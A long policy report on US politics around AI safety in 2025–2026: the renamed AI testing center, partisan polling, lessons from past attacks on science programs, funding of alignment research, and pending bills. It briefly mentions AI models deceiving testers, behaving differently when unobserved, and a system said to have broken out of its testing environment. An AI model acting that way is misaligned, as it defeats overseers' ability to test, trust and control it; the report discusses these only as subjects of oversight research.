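On a favorable reading of the American record, the name change was a minor concession. MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, made this case in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* as soon as Lutnick announced the change. He called it a continuation of the institute's core mission and credited support from industry and from lawmakers of both parties. At the start of 2025, the administration had just revoked Biden's AI order and could have closed the institute without asking Congress. Instead it gave the office new tasks and signed up more companies. The center was able to publish draft methods such as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which are useful to testers everywhere regardless of the center's name.

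The unfavorable reading is that the center kept its work by giving up its independence. It accepted a mission of promoting American industry, which makes it awkward to publish negative findings about American products. The secretary who redefined its duties in 2025 can do so again, and the White House has since removed one director and stopped some of its reports. On this view, a testing body that can criticize only foreign companies has lost much of its value to the public, even if its methods are excellent.

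Both readings fit parts of the record, but they overstate the effect of the renaming. The center kept publishing for a year after June 2025, and the most serious interventions came between April and June 2026. By then, models such as Mythos were good enough at hacking that senior officials wanted to control who tested them and who saw the results. A small office not established by statute would have been easy to push aside under any name. CISA and the NSA gained the leading role because they had established security duties and much larger staffs, not because the center's old name still counted against it.

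The Burns case is the strongest evidence against that explanation, since concern about dangerous models would have been a reason to keep an expert. It suggests that officials also cared about whose side the center's leader was on. Comparing the center with the rest of NIST doesn't settle how much this mattered, because few other NIST offices test products from companies the president is publicly quarreling with.

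The two readings lead to different expectations about what the center will publish. If the work has survived intact, the center should eventually publish a full evaluation of an American frontier model, including results unfavorable to the model's developer. It has the access to do this through the five testing agreements now in force.

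## Whether AI safety has become a party issue

By late 2026, members of Congress disagreed about AI largely along party lines, while most voters in both parties still wanted tighter control of it. In the short run, politicians matter more for continuity because they fund and close technical programs, but voters also matter because attacking something popular is risky for a politician.

### What voters think

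In a 2025 Gallup survey, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant developing AI more slowly. The other answer offered was to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules.

The size of the party gap depends heavily on the question asked. Two of the largest surveys appear in the Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) and *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* covers a University of Pennsylvania survey. The table also uses a one-page set of results called *Trump and AI* and the Star-Telegram's report of a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group.

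| Question | Sample | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Anderson and Bishop, June 2025) | 5,023 | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| Put safety ahead of innovation in AI (*Trump and AI*, September 2026) | 1,007 | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| Support a formal government review of new models (Star-Telegram, June 2026) | 1,007 | 76% | 64% | 12 |
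| Have little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI (Pew Research Center, February 2026) | 5,119 | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| AI is developing too quickly (Labow, September 2026) | 2,140 | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026) | 1,330 | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump (same survey) | 1,330 | 73% | 8% | 65 |

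People in both parties feel much the same about AI, but they differ more when a question involves the government's record. The gap is huge when a question names two politicians, though in the Annenberg survey it was smaller for AI than for any other issue. It was 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy.

The parties are much further apart on climate change and guns than on AI. In a 2022 Pew survey, 78% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans called climate change a major threat to the country. The parties have differed by about 50 points or more on stricter gun laws in recent Gallup polls. On a similar question about AI, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation.

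Some opinions about AI have changed with the party that holds the White House. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats told Pew they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI. By 2026 Democrats were the less confident party, probably because many people were judging the president. The parties have also diverged in their opinion of OpenAI, whose reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to Axios (2026).

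It is less clear that opinion on AI's risks is dividing along party lines. In a spring YouGov (2026) poll, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly, a much smaller gap than AP-NORC found in September. The two pollsters use different samples and questions, so the smaller gap isn't good evidence of a trend.

Voters do not yet consistently favor either party on AI. In mid-September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead on which party voters trusted to handle AI. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage. In AP-NORC's poll, 39% said they trusted neither party.

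### Votes in Congress and the states

Politicians are more divided. For NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, a journalist sorted 256 members by their public statements and bills. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive about AI and nearly 60% of the Democrats were generally critical. Fewer than 15% of either party took the opposite view. The sorting was subjective, and about a dozen Democrats moved from "critical" to "mixed" after the journalist contacted their offices. A member can also be enthusiastic about AI and still want the government to test it.

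In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment from Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that removed the ban. Senators were less united than that vote suggests. A compromise to shorten the ban had collapsed the day before, and once the ban was certain to lose, even Ted Cruz, its leading Senate supporter, voted to remove it.

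Trump then pursued the same goal without Congress. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) describes a December 2025 executive order directing his administration to sue states that regulate AI and withhold money from them. Only 16% of likely voters, and 20% of Republicans, would bar states from regulating AI, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*.

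Democrats sponsored most of the best-known state laws.

| Law | Main sponsors | Governor who signed it | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado AI Act, 2024 | Democrats | Democrat | Discrimination by automated decisions |
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, 2025 | Republican | Republican | Harmful uses, such as encouraging self-harm |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Democrat | Democrat | Safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers |
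| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Democrats | Democrat | Safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers |

Of the laws on AI, those on frontier models are the closest to alignment research, and they came from states that Democrats control. But Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's legislature, proposed similar duties in 2026, and the White House opposed his bill. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, has a plan for limiting AI, the *Citizen Bill of Rights for Artificial Intelligence*, according to Patheos' *AI as Political Issue*. Republican officials outside Washington are evidently less united on AI than the party's leaders there.

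### Anthropic, "woke AI" and "doomers"

Anthropic is the AI company most closely associated with safety research. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but the company refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On February 27 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and called it a "radical left, woke company". The defense secretary declared it a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that adversaries might exploit. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures.

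The Pentagon reasonably argued that an elected government, rather than a contractor, should decide how the military uses its tools. That argument would apply equally to a conservative company, but calling Anthropic "radical left" is partisan relabeling. Critics could also point to real connections, since Anthropic had hired former Biden officials, including Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the government's testing institute. Collin Burns reportedly lost his job as director of the testing center because of the same association.

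The phrase "woke AI" refers to the political slant that many conservatives see in chatbots, not to AI safety. A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directed agencies to buy only models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Companies use the phrase too. In March 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI was advertising a version of its Grok model as the only "non-woke" AI.

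"Doomer" is a dismissive word for people who think AI could cause a catastrophe. David Sacks, while he was Trump's AI adviser, said in August 2025 that "Doomer narratives were wrong". The word describes a belief about technology and fits people in both parties, including Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. It becomes partisan when officials of one party use it against people their supporters already distrust.

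Democrats could also give safety research a partisan label. Brian Chen of the research institute Data & Society told NOTUS that technology companies are easy enemies for Democrats because they are visibly close to Trump. If Democrats treat everything AI companies do as Trump's project, safety research inside those companies could suffer by association.

### Campaign money

AI companies' executives and investors have funded two rival networks of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts AI super PACs' spending at $79 million across 68 congressional seats in the 2026 cycle. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's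 president, Greg Brockman. The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. The company gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not go to elections.

Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans, so neither is formally partisan. Their most expensive fight was within one party, in the Democratic primary for a New York City seat. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* reports that Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, was far from leading the race when Leading the Future first attacked him. By Sledge's count, the networks spent $21.3 million on the race, about 42% of their spending on all primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

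The money has probably made AI safety look more like a contest between companies, which gives politicians a reason to ask whose side a researcher is on. It did not simply pull the parties apart.

### Worries that both parties share

Voters in both parties worry about losing jobs and about losing control of AI. *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, reports an early October Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 84% of registered voters thought AI threatened American workers and 62% feared it could escape control and endanger humanity's future. In AP-NORC's poll, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans said keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government.

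Some Republicans in Congress have acted on these worries. In 2025, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced one bill to keep AI companions away from children and another to make developers submit advanced models for federal testing, which covers loss of control. *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and a government-designed test.

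The administration's turn toward testing in 2026 also weakened the party label, because Republicans could now support testing without opposing Trump. Competition with China, however, reinforces the label. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split on whether to slow down and risk falling behind other countries, and Trump's voters were especially likely to value keeping the lead.

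### How party leaders shape opinion

Few voters can judge whether an AI model that behaves well in a test will behave well afterward. On questions like this, people often rely on politicians they already trust. Political scientist John Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that when leaders of both parties agree, people's opinions tend to move in the same direction. When leaders disagree, the people who follow politics most closely divide first, because they hear what the leaders say and know which ones are on their own side.

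Opinion on climate change followed this pattern. In the late 1990s, nearly equal shares of Democrats and Republicans told Gallup that global warming had already begun to have effects, but by 2008 the gap exceeded 30 points. Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins (2012) combined 74 surveys from 2002 to 2010 to find out what changed public concern. They found that statements and votes by party leaders had a large effect, as did the economy, but they detected no effect from extreme weather.

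People may also react against the other party's leaders. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula (2021) found that news coverage of climate change had carried more messages from Democratic politicians than from Republican skeptics, and that Republican voters grew more skeptical partly in response. If so, prominent Democrats can make a subject partisan by championing it.

Political scientists disagree about how much leaders create partisan divisions. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 18*, argues that in the last realignment party leaders made their positions clear, and voters who already held consistent views then sorted themselves into the party that matched. If so, AI may not divide the public neatly along party lines, because worry about it is common among both liberals and conservatives.

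Republican voters have not adopted Trump's AI policy as their own. *Trump and AI* reports that 77% of them approved of how he was doing his job, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI and 42% were unsure. A clear, repeated message from Trump could turn many of the unsure against safety work, though Hawley, Bannon and DeSantis give Republicans a competing message, which climate scientists mostly lacked.

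### The November 2026 elections

Democrats won the House and the Senate (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). As Hashim (2026) observed the next morning in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, AI does not seem to have decided most votes. Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive race was $4.8 million for the Republican Darline Graham, who lost South Carolina's Senate election. But most Republicans backed by either network lost in the closest races, so those results are poor evidence of what voters think about AI safety.

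Voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and that opposition crosses party lines. Activists with ties to the conservative Tea Party movement have protested against data centers, according to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026). Their complaints are mostly about electricity bills and land, which have little to do with whether AI systems behave as intended.

Hashim expects Congress to pass a strong law in early 2027, with mandatory testing of the most powerful models. Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump keeps his veto. Senate Democrats would also need some Republican votes to overcome a filibuster, and how they get those votes may affect whether AI safety is seen as a partisan issue. If Merkley and Stecula's finding about climate also applies to AI safety, a campaign led almost entirely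 by Democrats could push Republican voters away from a position most of them now hold.

### Three kinds of work under one name

People use "AI safety" to mean alignment research, AI regulation, or work on bias, and each has become associated with a political party to a different degree.

Work on bias has the strongest partisan label. Democrats have tried to stop algorithms from discriminating by race or sex, while Republicans have tried to stop chatbots from favoring liberal views. Researchers can study both with similar methods, such as changing one detail in a prompt and measuring how the answers differ. But each party now claims only half of the subject, as the Trump administration's 2025 terms for the testing center's partners showed.

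AI regulation is clearly a partisan issue in Congress, but less so among voters. The disagreement over regulation is partly the usual one about how much government should constrain business, and it would exist even if nobody disputed the research.

Alignment research itself has barely acquired a partisan label. The Trump administration has requested some of it, and keeping AI under human control is popular in both parties. But none of the poll questions above asked about alignment research directly, and most voters have probably never heard of it, so its obscurity protects it at least as much as the popularity of its goal does.

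Alignment research risks being treated as partisan because of its associations. Many alignment researchers work or have worked at Anthropic, some of their funders also support regulation, and the field shares the word "safety" with work on discrimination and misinformation. An official who wants to cut "woke" or "doomer" programs may cut alignment research without checking what kind of work it is.

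## Which protections held, and what they offer alignment research

The political attacks on technical programs since the mid-1990s did very different amounts of damage.

| Case | Label | Means of pressure | What it lost | What survived | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun violence research, 1996 | Taxpayer-funded gun control | Rider and loss of money | Most CDC funding, new recruits | Studies with Justice Department, state and foundation money | 23 years until Congress agreed on dedicated money |
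| NCAR, 2025 | Left-wing climate alarmism | Plan to break it up | Specialist staff | Supercomputing center, under a court order | Unresolved |
| CDC vaccination data, 2025 | A corrupt agency's data | Unexplained pauses, staff cuts | Frequent updates | Annual surveys, state records | Partial |
| NIH grants, 2003 | Abuse of taxpayers' money | House vote, list of names | Studies that researchers dropped | Every listed grant | Unknown |
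| OTA, 1995 | Biased, later slow and redundant | End of funding | The whole office | Its statute | 24 years until GAO had a dedicated team |
| National Biological Survey, 1996 | A tool of environmentalists | Merger, smaller budget | Independence | Most staff and laboratories | Work continued |
| AHCPR, 1995 | Part of Clinton's health plan | Budget cut | Clinical guidelines | Research grants, until 2025 | Budget within four years, guidelines never |
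| CISA's election work, 2025 | Censorship | Removal of staff and money | Election specialists, most free testing | Some website reviews | Slight |
| PEPFAR, 2023 | A Democratic program | Refusal to renew, then an aid freeze | Five-year renewals, regular public data | Most of its appropriation | Unresolved |
| US AI testing center, 2025 | Censorship and regulation | New duties, removal of a director, publication halt | Work on discrimination and for regulators | Testing, company agreements | Reports on Chinese models within six weeks |

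The table can show which protections helped programs after they were attacked, but not which ones prevent attacks, because every program in it was attacked.

### Statutes and staff rights

An authorizing statute is most useful when it sets a duty that people would notice if officials skipped it. The law on nuclear weapons names who must assess them each year and forbids cabinet secretaries to change the assessments. A law that only creates an office is much weaker. The law that created OTA is still in force 31 years after the office closed. Seeking a statute also gives opponents a chance to attach conditions. In 1993 the House added restrictions to the bill for the National Biological Survey, and the bill still died in the Senate.

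Job protections don't guarantee that employees can keep working. A court order kept many CDC employees on the payroll, but the agency left hundreds of them on leave. Strong protections also make it harder for managers to dismiss poor performers or move staff to new priorities.

Canada's federal scientists won a different right, to speak publicly about their research. Under Stephen Harper, the Conservative prime minister from 2006 to 2015, scientists generally needed approval from communications staff before answering reporters. In 2011 Kristi Miller, a government geneticist, published a study in the journal *Science* on why so many sockeye salmon were dying before they could spawn. Officials in the department that serves the prime minister stopped her from giving interviews about it.

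Two years later the scientists' union, the Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada, surveyed its members. About 4,000 answered, and 90% of them said they couldn't speak freely to the media about their work. Nearly a quarter said someone had asked them to leave out or change information for nonscientific reasons.

The Liberals won the 2015 election and lifted the restrictions within days of taking office. The union wanted a protection that a later government couldn't withdraw with a memo, so it bargained for a clause in its members' contracts. Under the agreement it reached in December 2016, scientists may speak about science and their own research without being official spokespeople, as long as they respect the public service's code of ethics. A scientist whose manager forbids an interview can file a grievance. Parliament could still override the contract by law, but it would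 have to do so openly.

In the union's next survey, in 2017, the share of scientists who felt unable to speak freely had fallen, but only to 53%, and the government's own change of policy probably accounts for much of that fall. The Liberals have governed Canada ever since, so nobody knows how well the clause would work against hostile ministers. The clause has a drawback for any government, because a scientist may publicly contradict a minister on a matter of fact. It also doesn't protect a scientist whose laboratory loses its budget.

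At the US testing center, a clause like this could protect an employee who explained a published finding to a reporter. It couldn't make the center publish the finding, or let anyone reveal a company's secrets.

### Several funders, outside hosts and copies

Having several federal funders protected gun research from Congress after 1996 but not from the administration in 2025. Agencies under one president offer no more protection than a single funder when the threat comes from the White House. Researchers also spend time on applications and reports for each additional funder, and each funder has its own interests.

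A host outside government can keep a program going after the government gives it up. At the Experimental Lakes Area in Ontario, scientists alter whole lakes, for instance by adding a pollutant, and track the effects for years. The Harper government announced in 2012 that it would stop running the site. In 2014 a nonprofit, the International Institute for Sustainable Development, took it over with help from the Ontario government, and the long-term records continued. An outside host can also sue, as UCAR did over NCAR's supercomputing center.

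But outside hosts can be pressured in other ways. Stanford University, though private, gave up its election research after subpoenas and lawsuits. Outside hosts also lack a government's powers. In Scientific American, Jennifer Nuzzo, who directs Brown University's Pandemic Center, welcomed the state health alliances but said they would not replace what the CDC used to do. For example, states have relied on the CDC to send epidemiologists when an outbreak crosses state lines.

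Copies are the cheapest protection, but they preserve only what already exists, such as NCAR's public climate code or old CDC figures.

AI researchers already share a lot of software. UK AISI, for example, gives away Inspect, its program for testing AI models. Sharing the test questions is riskier, because a developer may train a model on them, even by accident, and the model's scores then mean little. A sensible compromise is to publish the software and method but keep some questions private.

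### Names, advocacy and sponsors

There is little evidence that a neutral name helps. MeriTalk notes that the US center survived the change from Biden to Trump with a new name and mission statement, but nobody can say whether it would have closed under the old name. Dropping the word "Survey" did not help the National Biological Survey. A new name also gives officials an opportunity to change an organization's duties.

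Separating research from advocacy has worked better, though not always. AHCPR stopped issuing guidelines, and its research continued for more than 25 years. CISA stopped forwarding posts to social media platforms but still lost its election work. The drawback of this separation is that someone else, perhaps with a financial interest, has to say what the evidence implies.

In principle, alignment researchers can fairly easily separate their findings from policy positions. They can report that a model deceived its testers in 12% of trials without taking a position on whether the government should license AI developers. This is harder in practice because some organizations do both research and advocacy. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, has a separate lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. This arrangement satisfies the tax authorities, but a hostile politician may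 ignore the distinction.

Sponsors in both parties can defend a program's budget, even against a president of their own party. For fiscal 2026 a Republican Congress rejected the administration's plan to cut NIST's research and standards work by $150 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS Conference Bill Summary*. PEPFAR had sponsors in both parties for twenty years but lost many of them over abortion. Keeping their support had also required compromises, such as the abstinence quota, that many health experts considered harmful.

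### Where alignment research happens

Alignment research is more spread out than climate modeling or disease surveillance, and much of it doesn't depend on the US government's money.

| Where | Who pays | What a US administration can reach | Other main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Customers and investors | Federal contracts, export licenses, visas | Competition with products for staff and computing |
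| Nonprofits, such as METR, Redwood Research and FAR.AI | Mostly foundations and wealthy donors | Tax status, visas | Dependence on a few donors |
| Universities | Federal agencies, foundations, companies | Grants, overhead payments, visas | Lack of access to the best models |
| US testing center | Congress | Nearly everything | Loss of staff to companies |
| UK AISI and its grants | British government, with partners | Access to American models | British politics and budgets |

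Companies have the largest teams and the closest access to the most capable models. A president can't cancel their research directly, but he can hurt the business that pays for it, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed.

Commercial pressure can end a company's research even without political pressure. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's two leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had taken a back seat to products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Some of the work continued in other teams and at other companies. Having several companies in the field helps research continue, but competition pushes all of them to put products ahead of safety.

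Universities are the most exposed to a change of administration. NSF's main program on safe AI systems was a $20 million partnership with the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), so part of the money came from a source no president controls. Stand Up for Science Foundation notes that the president's 2027 budget would cut NSF's funding and concentrate the rest on AI, quantum technology and a few other priorities.

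That doesn't necessarily favor alignment. In July 2026 the government pledged $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed science (Kovac, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, 2026). A budget line labeled "AI" can pay for research that uses AI to design a battery while research into whether an AI system is hiding something disappears.

Foundations could replace many of the university grants, which are small by their standards, but the government's tests would be much harder to replace. Private groups such as METR have tested models before release, but only when a company let them. They also can't see most classified information. To judge whether a model's answer would really help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester needs to know the right answer, which governments keep secret.

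Foreign funding offers some protection against the loss of domestic grants. UK AISI's Alignment Project accepts applicants from other countries, including the United States, so an American researcher who lost an NSF grant could apply. Its founding partners included Canada's AI safety institute, the American philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. The fund had grown to £27 million by February 2026, after OpenAI and Microsoft joined.

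British testing is more vulnerable to US government decisions than British grants are, because most of the models UK AISI tests are American. Export controls like those on Mythos and Fable could limit its access to them.

### A program that loses half its money

Suppose a university group plans a five-year program to test whether AI models behave differently when they seem unobserved. Its eight researchers each cost $500,000 a year including computing, for a total of $4 million a year. A federal agency pays half and the university pays the rest. The group plans to test the newest models every three months, for 20 rounds in all. Halfway through year two, the agency cancels its grant, and four researchers leave.

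The group had planned 40 researcher-years of work. It now gets 26, with 12 from eight researchers in the 1.5 years before the cut and 14 from the remaining four in the 3.5 years after it. Suppose also that one of the people who left was the only one who understood the testing software. The others spend two researcher-years rebuilding it and miss four rounds of tests.

Suppose the group also had a second outside funder, a foundation that takes six months to decide but replaces half of the lost federal money. The foundation would pay for two researchers for the last three years, adding six researcher-years. If the group had instead published its code with good instructions from the start, and another university was already using it, nobody would have to rebuild anything and the tests would continue on schedule.

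| | Neither | Foundation only | Shared code only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher-years paid for | 26 | 32 | 26 | 32 |
| Spent on rebuilding software | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Left for research | 24 | 30 | 26 | 32 |
| Rounds of tests completed | 16 | 16 | 20 | 20 |

The foundation's money buys more research, and the shared code saves the data series. The four missed rounds may be lost for good, because companies withdraw old models. The foundation would have achieved more by committing its money before the cut. Two of the four researchers could then have stayed, adding one researcher-year of work, and one of them might have been the person who knew the software.

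Shared code works well in this example because the program's main product is a repeated test. It would save much less in a program developing new theory. Neither remedy would help if the tests needed unreleased models that the researchers could reach only through a government agency.

### Bills to establish the US testing center

Several bills would give the US testing center the statute it lacks or create other federal checks on AI developers.

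| Proposal | Leading sponsors | Main provisions | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363 | Obernolte (R), Foushee (D) | Puts the center in law for five years, with $20 million a year | House committee approved it in June 2026 |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Cantwell and Hickenlooper (D), Young and Blackburn (R) | Puts the center in law, adds testing tools and work with allies | Introduced in the Senate in February 2026 |
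| Great American AI Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Puts the center in law, with $100 million a year; overrides many state AI laws for three years | Draft, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Independent audits and transparency reports for large developers | Introduced in the House in July 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Compulsory testing by the Energy Department | Introduced in 2025 |

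A version of the Future of AI Innovation Act cleared its Senate committee by voice vote in 2024 but went no further, even though it had sponsors from both parties. The current version does too, according to MeriTalk.

H.R. 9363 is the most detailed of the bills that concern only the center. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0, according to its *Opening Statement*. The committee worked from its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which would require the commerce secretary to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST. That would be the center's fourth name in about four years, but a future secretary couldn't change it alone.

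The bill would also require the White House to include the center's director in any interagency process on AI policy, and it would allow the director to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The center had no say when the White House made its big decisions on AI models in 2026.

The bill would not have prevented the center's worst moments that year. The commerce secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term or protection against dismissal. The director would be allowed, but not required, to publish evaluations. Information from a company would stay confidential unless the company agreed to release it, which could let a developer block the most revealing parts of a report on its own model. Congress could instead copy the stockpile stewardship law and require a yearly assessment that reaches lawmakers unchanged, with a classified annex if necessary.

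Most of the center's duties under the bill concern misuse and security, such as stopping people from getting around a model's safeguards. Alignment research has a smaller place. The bill mentions interpretability, the study of how models work internally, and a committee amendment strengthened that provision. Another amendment requires the center to assess trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own, which worry many alignment researchers because they may be hard to supervise.

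The bill's end date could cause trouble. If the bill became law in early 2027, the center's mandate would expire in early 2032, a presidential election year. Opponents would then only have to block its renewal, which is roughly what happened to PEPFAR.

### The center's budget

The bill authorizes $20 million but doesn't provide the money, and its sponsor considers the figure too low. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that Obernolte offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's limit of 15 experts hired outside the normal pay rules. Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee, said in his *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that funding should perhaps be higher than the amendments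 proposed. FedScoop reported that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has told Obernolte that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources". At $100 million a year, the center would have slightly more money than UK AISI.

The current appropriation gives the center only weak protection. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* quotes the explanatory statement for 2026, which gives NIST's AI research "no less than" $55 million but the center "up to" $10 million. Because the center's figure is a maximum, the administration could spend much less on it without going against the statement. The administration also reviews NIST's spending plan after Congress has provided the money, according to the budget timeline in *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026).

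The center's funding for 2027 is uncertain. In May, the House appropriations committee voted 32 to 28 to approve its bill (AERA, *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF*, 2026). The bill would cut NIST's research programs by $119 million, or 14%, to $725 million (House Appropriations Committee Democrats, *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*). NIST's director would then have to choose between funding the center and funding older laboratories with loyal users in industry.

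In April, 26 organizations asked House appropriators to increase funding for NIST and the center (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026). They include Carnegie Mellon University, the software company Workday, the centrist think tank Third Way and several AI safety groups. Their letter never mentions alignment and barely mentions danger. They argue mostly from competitiveness and Trump's own AI plan, which is probably shrewd, but money provided for competitiveness may go to work that makes models more capable.

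### Compulsory testing

OpenAI has asked for more than the administration wants. On the day of Trump's June order on voluntary testing, it called for a law requiring the center to test the most powerful models before release. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* points out that this would also suit OpenAI's business, because large companies can afford such reviews more easily than small ones, and cheap Chinese models might be shut out of the American market. OpenAI's interest in the proposal doesn't make it wrong, but Congress should expect companies to favor tests they know they can pass.

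Under OpenAI's version, the center could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that the requirement would bind only to the extent that the center had the staff and tools to keep up. An administration that disliked the law could therefore defeat it by leaving the center's posts vacant, much as layoffs stopped AHRQ's grants.

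The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would avoid part of this problem by giving the job to the Energy Department. The department's laboratories already have large budgets, supercomputers and staff with security clearances. But they have less experience testing commercial software on a company's schedule, and an alignment team there might have to compete with weapons programs for attention.

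The FRONTIER Act relies on independent auditors, which would spread the work beyond one agency. It has also drawn an unusually direct argument about loss of control from Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican. She is quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte) citing an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

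These bills will lapse if Congress hasn't passed them by January 3, 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them under Democratic majorities. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, will then be in line to chair it. She sponsored the Senate bill on the center with two Republicans, but in October she proposed her own framework on catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Whether she finds Republican partners for it will be an early sign of how AI safety fares in the new Congress.
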